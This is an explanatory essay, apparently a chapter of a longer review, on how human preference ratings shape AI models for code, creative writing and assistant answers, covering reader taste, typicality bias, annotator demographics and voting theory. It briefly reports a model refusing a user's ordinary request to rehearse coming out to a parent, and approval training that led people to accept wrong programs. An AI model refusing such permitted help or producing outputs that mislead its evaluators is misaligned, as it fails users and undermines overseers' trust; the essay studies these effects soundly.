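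But formatting alone can't explain the correlation with instruction following. Zhong and colleagues found that a mixture of correctness and instruction following predicted Arena's ratings best, whether or not they used the adjusted ratings. Correctness counted for more on contest problems, and instruction following counted for more on everyday ones. That pattern would be unlikely if voters only liked tidy code, though the comparison depends on which problems the researchers used to score the models rather than on which requests the voters made.

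Comments can make bad code look good. Liu and colleagues trained two small language models to compare programs without comments, then tested them on programs with the comments left in. Accuracy in judging correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for one model and from 59.5% to 53.3% for the other. The researchers suspect that good-looking comments hid faults in the code. The models' unfamiliarity with comments could also explain the fall, because one of them did slightly better than before, at 60.5%, once its training included comments. The study tested only automatic judges, and people may be harder or easier to fool.

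How much a preference is worth depends a lot on who gives it. Fawzy and colleagues surveyed 162 people who produce software by describing it to an AI tool and judge the result mainly by running it. A third had no programming training, a third were novices and a third were professionals. All three groups had similar opinions of the quality of AI-generated code and knew about its limitations. But about 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, while the only people who said they never did had no training.

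People who can't read code can still usefully judge whether a game is fun or a web page looks right. But their preferences don't measure readability, and a proper set of tests is a better check of whether a program works than one successful run. As more people without programming training use coding tools, votes from the general public may depend less on the code and more on what appears on the screen. Training a model on approval could make this worse. In an experiment with programming problems, Wen and colleagues found that such training made people more likely to accept wrong programs.

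A more direct experiment would use pairs of programs that pass the same thorough tests. Some programmers would say which they preferred, and others, without knowing these preferences, would add a feature to each. If the preferred programs were quicker to change and the changes introduced fewer bugs, the preferences would reflect more than tidiness. Researchers could also vary only a program's layout and comments to see how much presentation affects preferences.

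### Tests first, then people

A developer should trust tests to check that the Battle of Hastings quiz accepts "William" and rejects "Harold", as long as someone has checked the tests. If a test keeps rejecting programs that experienced programmers consider correct, the test may be wrong. Running time is also easy to measure, and programmers misjudged it too often for their opinions to be a good substitute. For security, an automatic analyser and a specialist would both be better than a vote among generalists.

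An automatic check can also settle whether code follows a request to use a loop or keep lines short, so preference ratings aren't needed there. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't capture other qualities, such as whether the code is easy to maintain and whether the overall design is elegant. For these, preferences are the best evidence available, and they should come from programmers who can read the code, preferably those who will have to maintain it. Whether a tool saves programmers time is a separate question, and answering it reliably requires timing their work.

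Running the tests first also makes better use of the programmers' time. If a model writes eight versions of the marking function, there are 28 possible pairs to compare. At 23.4 minutes of the programmers' time per pair, comparing them all would take almost 11 hours, and a neat version that marks "Harold" as correct might win. If only three versions pass the tests, comparing the remaining three pairs would take about 70 minutes, and the programmers can spend that time on qualities the tests can't measure.

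## Creative writing: whose taste the ratings record

No unit test or reference book can settle whether a short story is good, so when readers disagree, someone has to decide whose judgement counts. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume thought that beauty is a matter of feeling, but that some judgements of literature are plainly better than others. His standard was the joint verdict of good critics, meaning people with delicate perception and long practice who have compared many works and put aside their prejudices.

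To explain why such people deserve trust, Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap, which explains both tastes. No such physical evidence can confirm a critic's judgment of a short story, so a reader who doubts the critics has to take their word for it.

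The alternative is to trust the majority of readers. Authors write for readers, so a book that most of them enjoy succeeds in at least one respect. Hume gave weight to popularity if it lasted for centuries, as Homer's had. Training on ratings follows the majority of annotators by default, and they have usually read each text once, quickly. The choice matters only if practised judges and ordinary readers prefer different texts, and several experiments suggest that they do.

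### Easy poems and difficult ones

Porter and Machery (2024) used 50 poems by ten poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath, and 50 imitations by ChatGPT-3.5 in a study called *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They asked ChatGPT for a short poem in each poet's style and kept the first five results for each poet, regardless of quality.

In one experiment, each participant read five poems by one poet and five imitations, and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. In the other, participants scored ten poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and wit, and tended to score the imitations higher. About 90% of participants read poetry a few times a year or less, and two-thirds didn't know their assigned poet's work at all. Those who reported more experience did no better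 at guessing.

Porter and Machery think people preferred the AI imitations partly because they were easier to understand. Participants complained that a poem "doesn't make sense" more often when a human had written it. A simple poem conveys a mood or an image immediately, and these participants had little reason to study a difficult one closely enough to appreciate it.

Davis (2024), a computer scientist, accepts this explanation in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* but calls the study's title misleading. He read the imitations and found almost nothing original in them. In one imitation of Allen Ginsberg, art is a beacon of hope "that helps us to cope and to cope". The imitations are also easy to recognise. One was a passage of Chaucer, and 42 of the other 49 used four-line stanzas, nearly always with one of two rhyme schemes. Davis attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it has that form,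 or if it is a single couplet or a Shakespearean sonnet. This rule is right about 88% of the time for both the human poems and the imitations. The participants therefore failed to tell the poems apart because they did not know what to look for.

Their preference is harder to dismiss. Davis thinks it is close to an objective truth that a real Whitman poem is better than its imitation, because one could define measurable criteria, such as richness and depth, on which the real poem would score higher. But choosing those criteria over ease of reading already favours the practised reader's taste. Davis also knew who had written each poem, which can influence judgement. He describes an experiment that the critic I. A. Richards published in 1929, in which students assessed 13 poems without knowing who wrote them. They praised a piece by Alfred Noyes that George Orwell later called "completely spurious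 bombast", and responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne, whose reputation was then at its height.

Davis allows that it may be perfectly reasonable to prefer a cheery, shallow poem. He also suspects that popular poets such as Kipling and Frost would have done better against ChatGPT than Eliot and Plath did. The participants were probably reporting accurately what they enjoyed on a quick reading, but that doesn't settle whether a model should learn to write for that kind of reading.

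### Trained writers and general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked practised and ordinary readers to judge the same texts. They had 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing and three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) write passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each passage, the writers and models received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of what should happen.

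For a second comparison, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's works. The fine-tuning was supervised, with descriptions of the passages as prompts, and used no ratings.

The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. In some comparisons, readers chose the excerpt that was better written, and in others the one that better captured the author's style. Altogether, readers made 10,920 judgements.

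The paper reports the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If readers choose the AI excerpt 58% of the time, its odds are 0.58 / 0.42, or 1.38, and the human excerpt's are 0.42 / 0.58, or 0.72. Dividing 1.38 by 0.72 gives an odds ratio of about 1.9. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means readers preferred the human writing. The table adds the share of comparisons the AI excerpt won, calculated from each ratio.

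| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

When trained writers compared human excerpts with those from the prompted models, they chose the human one for quality 73% of the time, less than three times as often as the AI one. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the writers' preference as six- to eight-fold, but those figures are odds ratios, which make these preferences look stronger than they are. The writers still differed greatly from the general readers, who preferred the AI excerpts.

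The general readers hardly agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted models' excerpts, with a kappa of 0.08, against 0.41 for the trained writers. But a group can have a clear collective preference even when its members barely agree. Suppose every reader picks the AI excerpt at random 57% of the time. Two readers then make the same choice in 0.57² + 0.43², or 51%, of cases. That is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0. Yet over the 2,850 judgements the general readers made, the AI excerpts would win by about 1,620 to 1,230, which is much too wide a margin to be luck. The readers' choices therefore reveal little about which excerpt in a particular pair is better, but they do show a mild preference for something the AI excerpts had in common.

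By contrast, when the trained writers judged the fine-tuned models, they chose the AI excerpt for quality only 58% of the time, but their kappa rose to 0.67, which means two of them would agree on about 84% of pairs. They usually preferred the same excerpt, which was sometimes the model's and sometimes the human's.

Pooling all the readers' votes would hide the difference between the two groups. Three trained writers and 19 general readers judged each pair from the prompted models. If all 22 votes count equally, the AI excerpt wins about 53% of the time. A reward model trained on the pooled votes would learn to slightly favour the kind of text that trained writers rejected nearly three times out of four.

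### What the reversal rules out

In the second comparison, the same trained writers, still unaware of who had written what, preferred the fine-tuned model's excerpts to those of their own peers. This counts against professional hostility to machines as the explanation for their first judgment.

The trained writers may still have been objecting to a style they recognised. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more confidently it flagged a prompted excerpt, the less often trained writers chose it, while general readers' choices hardly changed. Among the trained writers, the density of clichés accounted for 16% of this link, and three measured features of style together accounted for 25%, leaving most of it unexplained. The experiment also can't separate a dislike of clichés in themselves from a dislike of clichés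 for sounding like ChatGPT, because both would lead a writer to make the same choices.

The trained writers' preference for the fine-tuned excerpts is also less certain than their rejection of the prompted ones. The confidence interval for quality runs from 1.16 to 3.02, which is equivalent to the fine-tuned excerpts winning between 52% and 63% of comparisons. Each fine-tuned model wrote only one excerpt, and the task supplied both the style and the events, so the result doesn't show that a model can invent a good story. The general readers may not always have read carefully, because the two excerpts could run to 900 words and the researchers excluded only people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. However, readers had to explain each choice in two or three sentences, which would have discouraged pure guessing.

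But the general readers' taste doesn't seem unique to this experiment. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a blind quiz the *New York Times* published in 2026, in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI ones.

### What different readers reward

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to identify which text features each kind of reader responds to. They combined five datasets in which 101 readers had judged 1,471 stories and film synopses. For every text, they measured 17 features, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary, changes of emotion and predictability to a language model. They then trained a separate model for each reader to predict, from the differences between two texts, which one that reader would score higher, and grouped the readers by the features their models relied on.

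The readers fell into two groups, one made up mostly of non-experts and the other mostly of experts. The first group cared most about readability and rich language, while the second gave more weight to the development of themes, variety of rhetoric and movement of feeling. This could explain why some studies find AI stories better than human ones and others find them much worse, since the studies asked different people.

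Differences between the datasets weaken the comparison of expert and lay readers. Only 13 of the readers were critics or professional writers, and the two datasets that include them, out of five, have no lay readers. The texts and questions also differ between datasets. In one, experts answered 14 yes-or-no questions about creativity, while readers in the others used rating scales. Part of the apparent difference in taste may come from these differences in texts and questions. The method also measures how much a feature affects a reader's choices, but not whether the reader likes it. The experiment with Han Kang and Rushdie is better evidence that expert and lay tastes differ, because both groups judged the same excerpts.

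*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) records the taste of users of the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, who post stories in response to prompts and vote for the ones they like. It pairs stories written for the same prompt and treats the one with clearly more votes as the winner. It uses a pair only if the winner was posted later, so that the winner didn't have more time to collect votes. It also balances the pairs by length, because 65% of the winners were longer. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

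Reward models trained on these pairs predicted the winner 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose language model used as a judge. A reward model can evidently learn what this forum likes. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they found that winning stories often had a twist, a surprising joke or clever wordplay. A quiet story about the boy at Hastings in his brother's stolen boots might do badly there, even if a literary magazine's readers liked it. The researchers also note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that people vote partly for social reasons.

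Other readers shared the forum's taste only weakly. The researchers generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and used their reward model to pick the best and worst of each batch. Crowdworkers preferred the story it ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41% of the time. This is a small difference for the top and bottom stories out of 64. But if these crowdworkers agreed with one another as little as the general readers in the imitation experiment did, no single reward model could have predicted their individual choices well.

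### A lighthouse in half the stories

A group's taste in individual stories also doesn't determine what a good collection of them would look like. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from four recent models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using requests no more specific than "Tell me a story." A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the stories, someone called Elias in 26.5%, and at least one of the same 11 words in 88.3%. "Elias" was about 900 times as common in these stories as in a large sample of contemporary novels.

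A rater comparing two stories has no reason to mark one down for featuring a lighthouse if it is the first she has seen. The repetition shows only across many stories, whether one reader or a million ask for them. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, mention an earlier experiment in which AI assistance improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. "Mode collapse" is the usual name for a model's tendency to repeat a few kinds of output.

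Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that ratings contribute directly to this sameness, through what they call typicality bias. When two texts are otherwise equally good, annotators tend to prefer the more familiar and predictable one. The idea comes from psychology, where experiments have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and think better of text that is easy to process. The paper expresses it as a formula:

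reward = true quality + α × log probability under the base model

The base model's probability measures how typical the text is, and α is the strength of the bias. If α is 0, annotators reward only quality.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both far from zero. At an α of 0.57, annotators would prefer an answer about 64% of the time if its average log probability per token were 1 nat higher than the other's.

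The test has two weaknesses as evidence about fiction. First, HelpSteer consists of general requests to an assistant, where predictability is often a virtue. Second, two equally correct answers need not be equally good. The more probable one may be clearer, better organised or closer to what the user asked, so some of the measured bias may be a justified preference for those qualities.

### How a small bias becomes a large one

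The next step in the argument shows what reinforcement learning does with the bias. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible balance between reward and penalty has a known form. The trained model's probability for each text is proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Substituting the biased reward, and treating the base model as the starting model, gives

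(starting probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α / β

If two texts are equally good, the last factor is the same for both, so their relative probability depends only on their starting probabilities raised to the power γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely texts to likely ones. Suppose a model can choose among three equally good stories about Hastings, told by a soldier, a monk and a camp cook.

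| γ | Soldier | Monk | Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 5 | 92% | 7% | 1% |

The bias works as a tie-breaker, so it should do the most damage where many answers are equally good, as in fiction. When a question has only one right answer, the difference in true quality outweighs the bias.

The estimate of 0.57 can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because it applies to the average per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole text. But suppose the two stories are equally good and equally long, and the soldier's is more predictable than the cook's by an average of 0.1 nats per token. The bias adds 0.057 to its reward, so an annotator would choose it only 51% of the time. With β at 0.02, as in InstructGPT, training would multiply the odds of the model writing the soldier's story rather than the cook's by exp(0.057 / 0.02),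 or about 17. A preference too slight to notice in a few hundred comparisons could therefore change most of what the model writes. This calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the bias exactly and that training reaches its theoretical optimum. Real training stops short of that optimum, so 17 is an upper estimate.

### Ratings, examples or something else

Some recent evidence suggests that ratings are not the main reason trained models write more predictable stories. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed the short stories of two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through each stage of training and used an unrelated base model to measure how surprising the stories were. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses only example answers, made the stories 9% less surprising in one family and 25% less in the other. The next stage, direct preference optimisation on comparisons, caused no further drop,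 leaving the stories 7% and 24% less surprising than at the start. If typicality bias in the comparisons were the main cause, that stage should have made the stories even less surprising.

By another measure it did, since the stories became more predictable to each family's own fully trained model at both stages. A model's own writing is naturally predictable to it, but the pattern also held for OLMo-2 stories that neither scoring model had written. Predictable wording also differs from a repeated plot, since a thousand lighthouse stories could each contain surprising sentences. And the example answers may come from models trained on ratings, in which case the annotators' taste would have entered a stage earlier.

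Skobelev and colleagues cite research in which some model families lost the most diversity during supervised fine-tuning and others during preference optimisation. They also cite a study in which reinforcement learning on ratings reduced the variety of summaries but did not meaningfully change the variety of answers to general instructions.

Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source of the lighthouses in OLMo 3's training data, which the Allen Institute has published. The 11 words they studied are rare in the web text, including the fiction. This counts against the simplest version of the typicality account, in which training exaggerates what the base model already finds likely. The words are also uncommon in the stories used in later training. Only 3,053 of 78,958 contain any of them, so the model can't just be copying its most frequent examples.

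Their figures don't rule out the ratings as a cause, though. The words appear in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those for preference optimisation and 10.9% of those for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other stories, and towards harmless tales of clockmakers and lighthouse keepers. If that is right, the cause is a preference for safe material rather than for familiar prose.

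Skobelev and colleagues show that fine-tuning doesn't have to reduce variety. They measured how often two of a model's responses to the same prompt matched or resembled each other, and divided this by the figure for human responses. A ratio above 1 means the model's responses are less varied than people's. On three large social surveys, three of their four models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on enough human answers, all four came close to 1. On programming problems, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some were more varied than people, and fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. The paper also proves that the gap in variety must disappear as the model's predictions approach the human distribution. However, the experiments didn't include stories, and later training on ratings could still reduce variety.

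To separate the causes, researchers could train one copy of a fine-tuned model on ordinary comparisons of stories and another copy on comparisons in which the winner and loser were equally predictable. If typicality bias is responsible, the second copy should write more varied stories than the first. Removing the 3,053 stories from OLMo 3's data and repeating the training would test whether so few examples can have such a large effect. An easier check would be to count lighthouses in the rejected stories. Hamilton and Mimno counted them only in the accepted ones, so their figures don't show whether a lighthouse helped a story win.

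### Ways to get better stories

The clearest improvement so far came from training on good examples. After models were fine-tuned on a single author's books, trained writers went from preferring human excerpts 73% of the time to preferring the model's 58% of the time. Across all readers, the AI excerpt won most comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors. Fine-tuning this way isn't a general solution, because each model imitates one author. Each model also wrote only one excerpt, so the experiment can't show whether its stories would resemble one another. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that using authors' copyrighted books in this way should not count as fair use.

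Users can recover some variety without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues tell the model to "generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities" instead of asking for one joke, which tends to produce the same pun about a coffee that "got mugged". In creative writing, they report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as from a direct request, and human evaluation scores 25.7% higher. The gain may not come from asking for probabilities, because *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking only for many answers at once worked about as well. However, that test used questions with lists of possible answers.

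Developers can also reward novelty during training. Song describes one method that keeps rare, high-quality answers when choosing the training data, and another that rewards novelty and surprise along with usefulness. Novelty is hard to measure in a way that good writers would recognise. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers judged thousands of expressions in *New Yorker* fiction and AI-written passages. An expression counted as creative if it was original and made sense both on its own and in context. The researchers compared these judgements with a common automatic measure, how rare a sequence of words is in a huge collection of text.

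Rarer expressions were more likely to be creative, but about 91% of the judgements on the rarest quarter were negative. That share is high partly because the writers called only about 7% of all expressions original. The more serious problem for training is that in text by two open models, rarer expressions were less likely to make sense in context, a pattern that human writing did not show. GPT-5 had a character say blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", and a reward for rare wording could easily produce more phrases like that. A judge found a human author's "Even when you're here, you're not here" creative, though it uses only common words.

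Small language models are not yet reliable judges of novelty either. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked their models which of two texts was "more creative", a story or the same words in scrambled order. One fine-tuned model chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. When asked which text was "better", all the models passed the test.

Edits by professional writers offer a more precise signal than a choice between stories. If an editor removes the clichés from a model's story, the plot and characters stay the same, and the edited version is the one the editor judged better. A reward model trained on such pairs has fewer irrelevant differences to learn from, and the edits show which words were at fault. Such pairs are well suited to correcting the clichés, purple prose and needless exposition that earlier research, cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, found in AI fiction. Line edits would do less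 to fix a dull plot, and an editor who sees one story at a time has no more reason than any other reader to remove a setting that the model overuses, such as a lighthouse.

Developers could also build a reward model for each reader instead of looking for a shared taste. One person could then get cheerful rhymes and another difficult poems. Marco and colleagues did something similar when they trained a model of each reader's choices, though they did this to explain the choices, not to train a system to write. Many of their readers had judged only a few texts, however, and a simple measure such as sentence length or vocabulary can't capture why a particular story moved someone. A personal model would also learn what a reader enjoys today, which may not be what she would enjoy after reading more widely.

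## Whether annotators speak for the people who use the model

Annotators usually can't judge an assistant's answer as its intended reader, the way they could judge a short story, because someone else asked the question and has to use the reply. Even if annotators guessed every user's wishes correctly, users would still want different things from the same model. A user who is pleased with an answer at first may also regret it later.

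### Forty contractors and a waitlist

Ouyang and colleagues report that the roughly 40 contractors whose preferences InstructGPT learned were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey. Three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and they included Filipinos (22%), Bangladeshis (22%) and Americans (17%), or three or four people from each group.

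OpenAI chose its contractors with a screening test. Candidates had to roughly match the researchers in flagging sensitive passages and ranking answers, and write careful replies to delicate requests. The company couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise.

The screening test favoured people who already agreed with the researchers. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions about doubtful cases. For these reasons, Ouyang and colleagues count their own preferences among those the model learned. The screening may not have made much difference, though. A separate group of annotators, who took no screening test and supplied no training data, liked InstructGPT about as much as the screened group did. They agreed with one another on 77% of comparisons, compared with 73% for the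 screened group.

The customers whose requests OpenAI used were unusual too. For most of the project, they came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees, and about 96% of the requests were in English. Even annotators who understood these customers perfectly would have told OpenAI little about most of the people who use assistants now.

Stiennon and colleagues ran a similar optional survey of the people who compared summaries. Respondents varied in age, nationality and level of education, but were more likely to be White and American. The researchers add that if people might disagree about what a model should do, the annotators should include members of the groups it will affect.

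Differences between annotators and users matter more for some requests than for others. A Bangladeshi contractor can tell as well as an American user whether a summary leaves out the main point. But according to research that Gârbacea cites, models asked what a wedding looks like tend to describe a Western one, and annotators who had only been to Western weddings would not notice anything missing.

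Annotators of any background also don't have the need that prompted the request. "Write 200 words about the Battle of Hastings" could come from a teacher preparing a worksheet, a museum worker writing a sign for the battlefield, or a pupil with homework due. InstructGPT's annotators marked the intent as unclear in about 8% of test requests, but this one looks clear. Annotators also never use the answer, so their ratings miss problems that are discovered only in use. The teacher might find that half the class doesn't know what a fyrd is, and the museum worker might find that the text doesn't fit the board.

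Newer datasets narrow this gap by having people rate replies to their own messages. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations of this kind, and the balanced English portion of Community Alignment has about 17,800, from about 770 people. Most of these people are still crowdworkers, and someone who is paid to ask a question may have no use for the answer.

Recruiting a wider range of people doesn't guarantee that a reward model will learn from them. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models trained on Community Alignment were much worse at predicting the choices of people with no more than a secondary education, unless those choices were in the training data. These people wrote about the same topics as everyone else, in equally good English. Almost all of them joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the organisers added to include more people with less education. The reward models seem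 to have memorised this group's choices without learning much that helped predict the choices of its other members.

### What 1,500 people asked for

PRISM also asked people to describe in two to five sentences, in their own words, how they would tell an AI model to behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,500 people from 75 countries. The table shows, for some of their requests, how many people made them and how many asked for the opposite.

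| Trait | Wanted it | Wanted the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 |
| Friendliness and support | 348 | 6 |
| Politeness | 331 | 4 |
| Keeping people safe from harm | 319 | 0 |
| A human-like manner | 131 | 76 |
| Guardrails on what the AI will say | 106 | 38 |
| Influencing users' opinions | 12 | 265 |

Truthfulness was the most common wish, named by 49% of respondents, and no other wish reached 25%. These low percentages are weak evidence for Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's conclusion that different people want different things, because the answers averaged only 40 words and recorded whatever came to mind first. Only 22% asked for politeness, but few of the others can have wanted rudeness. As the researchers acknowledge, people may not mention what they take for granted.

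The traits that people wanted or objected to are better evidence, because they conflict and a single default manner can't suit everyone. Some respondents wanted an AI that could "act as a virtual friend", while others found a human-like one "very creepy". Some wanted warnings and refusals to protect users, and others called the same things censorship. One respondent complained that a model had refused to help rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

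People also meant different things by truth. Many just wrote "facts" or "accurate". Of those who said more, some wanted to hear all sides and make up their own minds, and some wanted authoritative sources, preferably a consensus of experts. Others trusted processes such as peer review. A few wanted unpopular truths, or truths they thought political correctness would suppress.

Readers' wishes conflict less often than the researchers imply. An encyclopedia entry could say that the evidence that an arrow struck King Harold in the eye is doubtful, name the sources, and report what historians think, and this would satisfy most readers. Conflict is harder to avoid when a reader distrusts the experts. In one PRISM conversation, a user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and considered the correct replies propaganda.

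Many wishes came with conditions, such as that the AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". The survey question, which was about how the AI should adapt to different settings, had encouraged this. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that choices between two answers can't capture such conditions. That is true of a single choice, but a reward model can still learn conditions that users state in their prompts if annotators have rated answers to prompts with and without those conditions.

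### Wanting the truth and getting it

The paper's boldest claim is that current methods fail to identify what people want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale infer this from the fact that well-funded models still hallucinate, meaning they state invented things as fact, although users plainly want accuracy. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a developer can know what users want and be unable to build it, just as drug companies know that patients want a cure for Alzheimer's disease but haven't been able to develop one.

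The researchers found more direct evidence when they checked 50 PRISM conversations. Twelve replies made factual claims, and nine of these contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. A reward model trained on those two choices would learn to prefer less accurate answers. But two cases are very few, and the users most likely missed the errors, as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study did. Users missing errors is a different problem from developers not knowing that people want the truth.

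They also cite research in which base models' confidence matched their accuracy fairly well, but models became overconfident after later training. This helps their case more, since the models could evidently judge their own accuracy to some extent before that training. It still doesn't show that ratings caused the overconfidence.

Researchers could test whether ordinary ratings are the reason a model hallucinates by training one copy on those ratings and another on ratings from people who were given a completed fact-check. If the second copy hallucinated much less, the ordinary ratings were the problem. If it hallucinated just as much, the model probably lacks the knowledge, or the training can't teach it to use what it has.

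### What a majority vote leaves out

Even if developers learned every user's wishes correctly, they would still have to combine them. Imagine that 60% of the people who ask about the Battle of Hastings mildly prefer a short answer, while the other 40% badly need sources, perhaps to defend something they are writing. The table gives invented values for how much each answer benefits each group.

| | Short answer | Answer with sources |
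|---|---|---|
| Benefit to each of the 60% | 1 | 0 |
| Benefit to each of the 40% | 0 | 5 |
| Share of votes | 60% | 40% |
| Average benefit | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The short answer wins the vote, although the answer with sources has more than three times the average benefit (0.4 × 5 = 2.0, against 0.6 × 1 = 0.6). Its average benefit is higher whenever the sources are worth more than 1.5 to the people who prefer that answer.

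In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a more serious example. A company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' ratings. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly benefits most applicants but seriously harms those who need the grant to afford college.

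Siththaranjan and colleagues call the applicant's income "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rating but isn't given to the reward model as input. The annotator's identity, mood and reading of the instructions can all be hidden context. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of answers compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. This is a score from a voting method, here the average share of comparisons an answer wins against all the others.

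A third answer shows how this differs from a simple majority. Suppose the batch also contains a rambling answer with the same sources as the sourced one. The 60% rank the short answer first, the sourced answer second and the rambling answer last. The 40% rank the sourced answer first, the rambling answer second and the short answer last.

| Answer | Against short | Against sourced | Against rambling | Average |
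|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sourced | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The short answer beats each of the others head to head, but the sourced one has the highest average. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these results gives the sourced answer a reward about 0.3 higher than the short one's, so the reward model wrongly predicts that most people prefer the sourced answer to the short one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every other one head to head.

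The failure helps in this case, because the sourced answer has the higher average benefit. But that answer wins only because somebody put a rambling answer in the batch, which is a poor reason for a developer to prefer it. The theorem also only approximates real training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites the objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of answers and changes while developers collect ratings.

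Voters can also manipulate a Borda count. If the 60% pretended to prefer the rambling answer to the sourced one, the sourced answer's average would fall to 40% and the short answer would win. A paid annotator has little reason to do this, but someone voting on a public site about a political question might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the reward model will usually rank answers by average benefit if the hidden influences are independent and affect every answer in the same way, as ordinary carelessness roughly does. However, they show that no method can guarantee this ranking from comparisons alone, since a comparison doesn't record how much anyone gains.

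Asking annotators how strongly they prefer an answer would supply some of the missing information, but people use such scales differently, and those who want sources would have a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving the most weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

One proposal is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one test, half of the annotators' choices in the training data were about helpfulness and half were about harmlessness, and the model wasn't told which was which. On prompts designed to trick an assistant, a standard reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. A model that predicted a range and judged each answer by the low end preferred the harmful answer 13% of the time. It was slightly less accurate on ordinary helpfulness,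 at 66% against 68%. A wide range can be a sign that annotators were using different standards, but the developer still has to decide which standard should take priority.

### A reward model for each user

Gârbacea would avoid much of this problem by letting models learn each user's preferences. If everyone in the Hastings example got the answer they wanted, the average benefit would rise to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, which is higher than if everyone got the same answer.

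Developers can personalise a model in several ways. The simplest is to put the user's stated preferences and past conversations in the prompt. They can also train a small set of extra parameters for each user, and one system that Gârbacea describes can serve thousands of these sets from a single graphics processor. Another method splits the reward into a part that everyone shares and a part for the individual, so that the model doesn't have to learn what a coherent sentence is from each new user. On LaMP, a benchmark for personalised tasks, Gârbacea reports that personalised models beat ordinary ones by 15–30%.

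Gârbacea calls personalisation a "Pareto improvement", meaning that it helps users with unusual preferences without harming anyone else. That is true only if the model predicts each user's preference correctly. In the Hastings example, suppose a user who gets the wrong kind of answer gains nothing, and the model is equally accurate for both groups. It must then be right more than 77% of the time to do better than giving everyone sources. It may also have little information about a new user. A short answer with the sources listed underneath would probably please nearly everyone without any prediction, so it would be sensible to look for an answer like that before building a profile of each user.

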